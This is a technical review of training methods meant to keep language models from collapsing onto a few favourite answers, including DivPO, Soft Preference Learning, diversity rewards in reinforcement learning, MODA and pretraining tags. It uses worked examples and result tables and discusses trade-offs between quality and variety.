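$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{R(y)/\alpha}$$

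Ordinary RLHF sets α = β, and preference matching sets α = 1 and β = 0. The table shows the result when raters prefer Lisbon 55–45, the reference model recommends it 60% of the time, and β is 0.05.

| α | Lisbon | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (ordinary RLHF) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, also has a DPO version:

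$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This loss still lowers the probability of the rejected answer, y_l, but the downward push fades sooner when α is larger. Suppose the reference model finds both answers equally likely and 90% of raters prefer the chosen one. With α = 0.1, the model matches that 90% preference when the chosen answer is about 3.5 billion times as likely as the rejected one. With α = 0.2, the ratio is about 59,000.

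Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method with raising a DPO model's sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities token by token. They plotted three measures of diversity, based on embeddings and a language model judge, against three measures of quality, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. It was best in six when they also included samplers that exclude unlikely tokens.

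Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, which the model usually gets right and where extra variety mostly adds mistakes. With 128 attempts per problem, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more of the hardest GSM8K problems than DPO, and it needed only 84 to match DPO's result. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was very large. They suggest that some disagreement among raters is random error, in which case exaggerating the majority's preference corrects mistakes.

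α is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows how much a given value will reduce quality. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a quality requirement. If quality means average reward, the solution belongs to the same family, and the requirement determines α.

### Rejecting common answers

Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change which answers it trains on. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen answer is the rarest of those whose rewards fall within a set percentage of the reward range from the top, and the rejected answer is the most common of those within the same percentage from the bottom. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by a language model judge.

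Suppose a model gives five answers to "Name a city worth visiting":

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Ordinary DPO | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, for the hills | 0.90 | 0.40 | Chosen | |
| Kyoto, for the temples | 0.88 | 0.20 | | |
| Braga, for the gardens | 0.80 | 0.02 | | Chosen |
| Any big city is fine | 0.30 | 0.30 | | Rejected |
| Atlantis, for the diving | 0.20 | 0.01 | Rejected | |

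The rewards span 0.70, so a setting of 20% puts answers scoring at least 0.76 in the top group and those scoring at most 0.34 in the bottom group. Ordinary DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which reinforces the model's favourite and rejects an answer it almost never produces. DivPO instead reinforces Braga and rejects the bland reply.

Because of the squeezing effect, it matters which answer is rejected, even when training doesn't also raise a chosen answer. If each answer is a single option in the softmax, a small training step that lowers the probability of Atlantis raises only Lisbon and "Any big city is fine", while Kyoto and Braga also lose probability. A small step that lowers "Any big city is fine" raises every other answer, including Atlantis.

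In the experiment where DivPO had its largest gains, most of the rejected answers were valid. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. It named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted answer had the same reward, so DivPO chose answers with rare details and rejected equally valid answers with common ones. The researchers also added some pairs in which the rejected answer was badly formatted, so that the model would keep following the format. The table gives results from 10,000 outputs per model. Variety is the number of distinct names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged across the three categories.

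| Training | Variety | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Repeats become more common as a sample grows, so the untrained model's variety would have been lower if more of its outputs had been valid. DivPO's real gain over that model is therefore larger than the table shows. The "45.6%" improvement over DPO reported in the abstract is in percentage points; DivPO's variety was more than six times DPO's.

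For stories, the setting that controls the size of the two groups trades quality for variety. The researchers trained models to suggest five keywords for a title, then had the original Llama model use those keywords to write 16 one-paragraph stories per title.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
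| DivPO, 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At 10%, DivPO recovered some of the variety that DPO lost, with almost no loss of quality. At 50%, it produced the most varied wording but scored below the original model, so some of the added variety came from worse answers. DivPO also requires more computation than training on an existing dataset, since the researchers generated and scored 100 keyword lists for each of 5,000 titles.

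In preliminary experiments for *DIVE* (2025), variety after training depended more on the variety of the examples selected for preference training than on that of the pool they came from. Its method first discards extreme outliers, because the most unusual answers are often bad. It then adds answers one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the selected set most varied.

### Rewards that fall as an answer becomes common

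Reinforcement learning can make a similar correction through the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its probability, which they estimate as the outcome's share p̂ of a group of samples:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \varepsilon)}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents extreme values. Suppose six of eight answers are Lisbon and two are Kyoto, all with a reward of 1. Each Lisbon now earns 1.33 and each Kyoto 4. GRPO subtracts the group's average of 2, leaving −0.67 for each Lisbon and +2 for each Kyoto. Training therefore pushes Lisbon down, although nobody has judged it bad, until the two are equally common.

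This scaling cancels the advantage common answers get from being sampled more often. In the simplified model, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. If Lisbon has a reward of 1, Kyoto 0.9 and a useless answer 0, their probabilities settle at 53%, 47% and 0%. But mediocre answers gain probability too. Ten kinds of answer with a reward of 0.1 each would together be as likely as Lisbon.

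The target also requires rewards with a meaningful zero. If two outcomes have rewards of 0.2 and 0, the target gives them 100% and 0% of the probability, but adding 1 to both rewards changes the split to about 55% and 45%. Reward models fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so the method is better suited to scores from a program that checks answers, as long as a program can also detect when two answers count as the same outcome.

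Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally good destinations. In two dimensions, GRPO almost always went to one destination, while the scaled version reached them all and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs no additional model, so it is among the least compute-intensive here.

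In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) reward rare final answers in mathematics. They found that training on problems a model can solve also narrows its answers to problems it can't. The reward gives GRPO no signal on unsolved problems, yet during training the model tried fewer different answers to them than the base model did in the same number of samples.

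Their bonus for an answer that the model has already given N times is

$$b = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right) - b_0$$

With b₀ = 0, the bonus is always positive. This setting helped models solve more training problems but did not reliably help on new ones, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. With b₀ = 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times it appears and a penalty from the fifth time on. The method switches the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, so that it does not penalise correct answers for repeating. Another version penalises answers that repeat within the current batch.

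The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for 700 steps with three random seeds, and measured pass@k on competition problems for k from 1 to 32 attempts. The version with b₀ and the batch version scored higher than GRPO at nearly every k. A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, so this method adds variety among wrong answers to help the model find the right one. Differential Smoothing instead gives its bonus only to rare correct solutions.

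### Rewards for differences in meaning

Counting outcomes doesn't work for stories or essays, where almost every text is unique. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes DARLING, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method that multiplies a quality score by a learned measure of difference. Suppose a recommendation of Lisbon, a common answer, scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for difference, Braga scores 0.8 and 0.6, and nonsense scores 0.05 and 1. The products are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.05. Multiplying keeps nonsense from scoring high just because it is unusual, but a large enough difference can still make up for mediocre quality.

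*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MODA, which uses a threshold instead. The model answers each prompt six times, and each time the system prompt assigns it a number, such as "You are role 3". The reward for answer i is

$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}} + \lambda_d\, g_i \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i \cdot e_j}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

where e_i is the answer's embedding and λ_q and λ_d are weights. The number g_i is 1 if the answer passes the quality threshold and 0 otherwise. An answer earns the diversity reward according to its distance from the most similar of the other five, so one outlier can't make five repeats look varied. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number.

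The threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5. An answer scoring 4 would then qualify for the diversity reward, although it is worse than the original model's average of 5. The separate quality reward still favours better answers, but the threshold alone doesn't guarantee that quality stays the same.

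When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B trained with MODA named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. Embedding diversity was 77% higher with MODA than when an untrained model received the same role numbers, so the roles alone do not explain the gain. Training on difference without the quality terms made answers even more varied, but the model's accuracy fell sharply when it used its roles.

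One of the printed examples shows why quality is hard to judge. MODA's answers were more varied than the original model's, but some fitted the prompt less well. The prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MODA named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four had "night" in the title, among them *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that seems unlikely to appear often in such lists.

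### Keeping the choice of subject from pretraining

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change the data. A language model labels short sections of the pretraining text with tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. During SFT, the example answers carry tags too, but the researchers exclude the tags from the loss. The model thus learns how to answer about a given subject without directly learning which subjects the examples favour. Its answers follow

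$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\; Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where R, the distribution of tags z for a prompt x, comes from pretraining, and Q, the way of writing an answer with those tags, comes from SFT. For the city prompt, R would decide between Lisbon and Kyoto, and Q would supply a well-written recommendation.

On a story task, the researchers measured variety by the entropy of eight features, such as the main character's name and the setting. Among models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary SFT 6.88 and the tagged version 8.30. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was about the same, at 62.4% for ordinary SFT and 62.3% with tags.

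They also tested directly whether narrow data produce a narrow model, which Karouzos and colleagues could only suggest from Olmo 3. They trained each model on about 200,000 short stories and changed only the number of topics, from five to 48. Under ordinary SFT, training on more varied topics made the topics of the model's stories more varied. With tags, the variety depended much less on the data.

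Developers can't easily add this method to an existing model, which is its main drawback. On a 1-billion-parameter model, Springer and colleagues measured an entropy of 6.64 after ordinary SFT, 7.06 when they used tags only during SFT, and 7.67 when pretraining also included them. They generated the tags with a 30-billion-parameter model, and the tags took up part of the pretraining budget in place of ordinary text.

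The experiments include no rejected answers, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference training. A developer could try leaving the tags out of the DPO loss as well. Rejecting a badly written recommendation of Kyoto would then lower the probability of that text without directly lowering the probability of choosing Kyoto. But the model produces the tags and the text with the same weights, so its choice of city might still shift.

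### Comparing the methods

The studies use different models, prompts and measures, so their percentages are not comparable. The table shows what each study tested and which answers each method can make more likely.

| Method | Measure of variety | Can worse answers gain? | Factual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | Match to reward model | Yes, according to preference | None |
| Soft Preference Learning | Mostly meaning | Yes, as α rises | Multiple choice |
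| DivPO | Wording | Yes, within the top group | None |
| Inverse-probability scaling | Distinct outcomes | Yes, according to reward | None |
| Bonus for rare outcomes | Final answers | Yes, deliberately | Mathematics only |
| DARLING | Meaning | Yes, if different enough | Multiple choice, in MODA's study |
| MODA | Meaning | Yes, above a threshold | Multiple choice |
| Annotations | Meaning | Yes, no quality filter | Multiple choice |

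Only *Forty Shades of Blue* directly compares three of these objectives. It trained Qwen3-8B with each one and tested the models without written-out reasoning. It measured diversity as the average embedding distance over four sets of open-ended prompts, and accuracy as the average over seven general tests, including TruthfulQA.

| Training | Diversity | Accuracy | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 62.9% | 22.2% |
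| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 37.7% |
| DARLING, its own choice of prompts | 0.229 | 62.7% | 43.2% |
| DARLING, MODA's prompts | 0.312 | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| MODA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 57.9% |

The comparison measures variety in meaning, which DivPO's own study did not, and DivPO still increased variety. But MODA's developers ran the competing methods themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully. DARLING's higher diversity on MODA's prompts came partly from worse answers. When asked to propose future research papers, the DARLING-trained model gave far more varied answers than the original model, but its quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

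The accuracy gains also need caution. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16% on MMLU before training, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The grader probably couldn't parse many of its answers, so training may have improved their format as well as the model's knowledge. Formatting could also have lowered the original Qwen3-8B's TruthfulQA score of 22.2%, since the model scored 64.9% when allowed to reason first. MODA raised the score with reasoning only to 67.2%. For GLM-4-9B, another open model, MODA lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 44.8% to 34.5%.

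Slocum and colleagues report a more consistent result on TruthfulQA and MMLU, where setting α slightly above β gave higher accuracy than DPO and made the model's confidence a better predictor of whether it was right. Like MODA's tests, these are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how many false claims the model makes in its own words.

### Questions with one right answer

One objection to all these methods is that variety is harmful when a question has only one right answer. A model that gives six different birthdays for Albert Einstein is wrong at least five times. If some raters are wrong about a fact, such as Portugal's capital, preference matching reproduces their mistake.

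Xiao and colleagues accept this and recommend matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. With DivPO, the developer sets the restriction by choosing which prompts to train on, but this training can still affect answers to other prompts. The annotation method limits variety to whatever the tags describe. For mathematics, Springer and colleagues suggest tagging the proof strategy but not the final answer, though they haven't tested this.

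With MODA, the user has to choose between a single answer and a varied set for each question. The model gives a single answer in its standard mode, without a role number, and a varied set when given several role numbers. The accuracy figures in the comparison come from the standard mode and the diversity figures from the varied one, so they don't show how accurate the varied answers are. Asking for a list, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, leaves the user with the same choice but requires no training.

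Many requests are partly open and partly closed. A biography can begin in many ways and emphasise different parts of a life, but each date in it has one correct value. Because a diversity reward applies to the whole text, it can reward a false date as well as a new emphasis. The quality score then has to penalise the false date, but a reward model trained on general preferences may not do so. A developer could instead give the diversity reward only to answers whose claims are supported by a fact-checking system.
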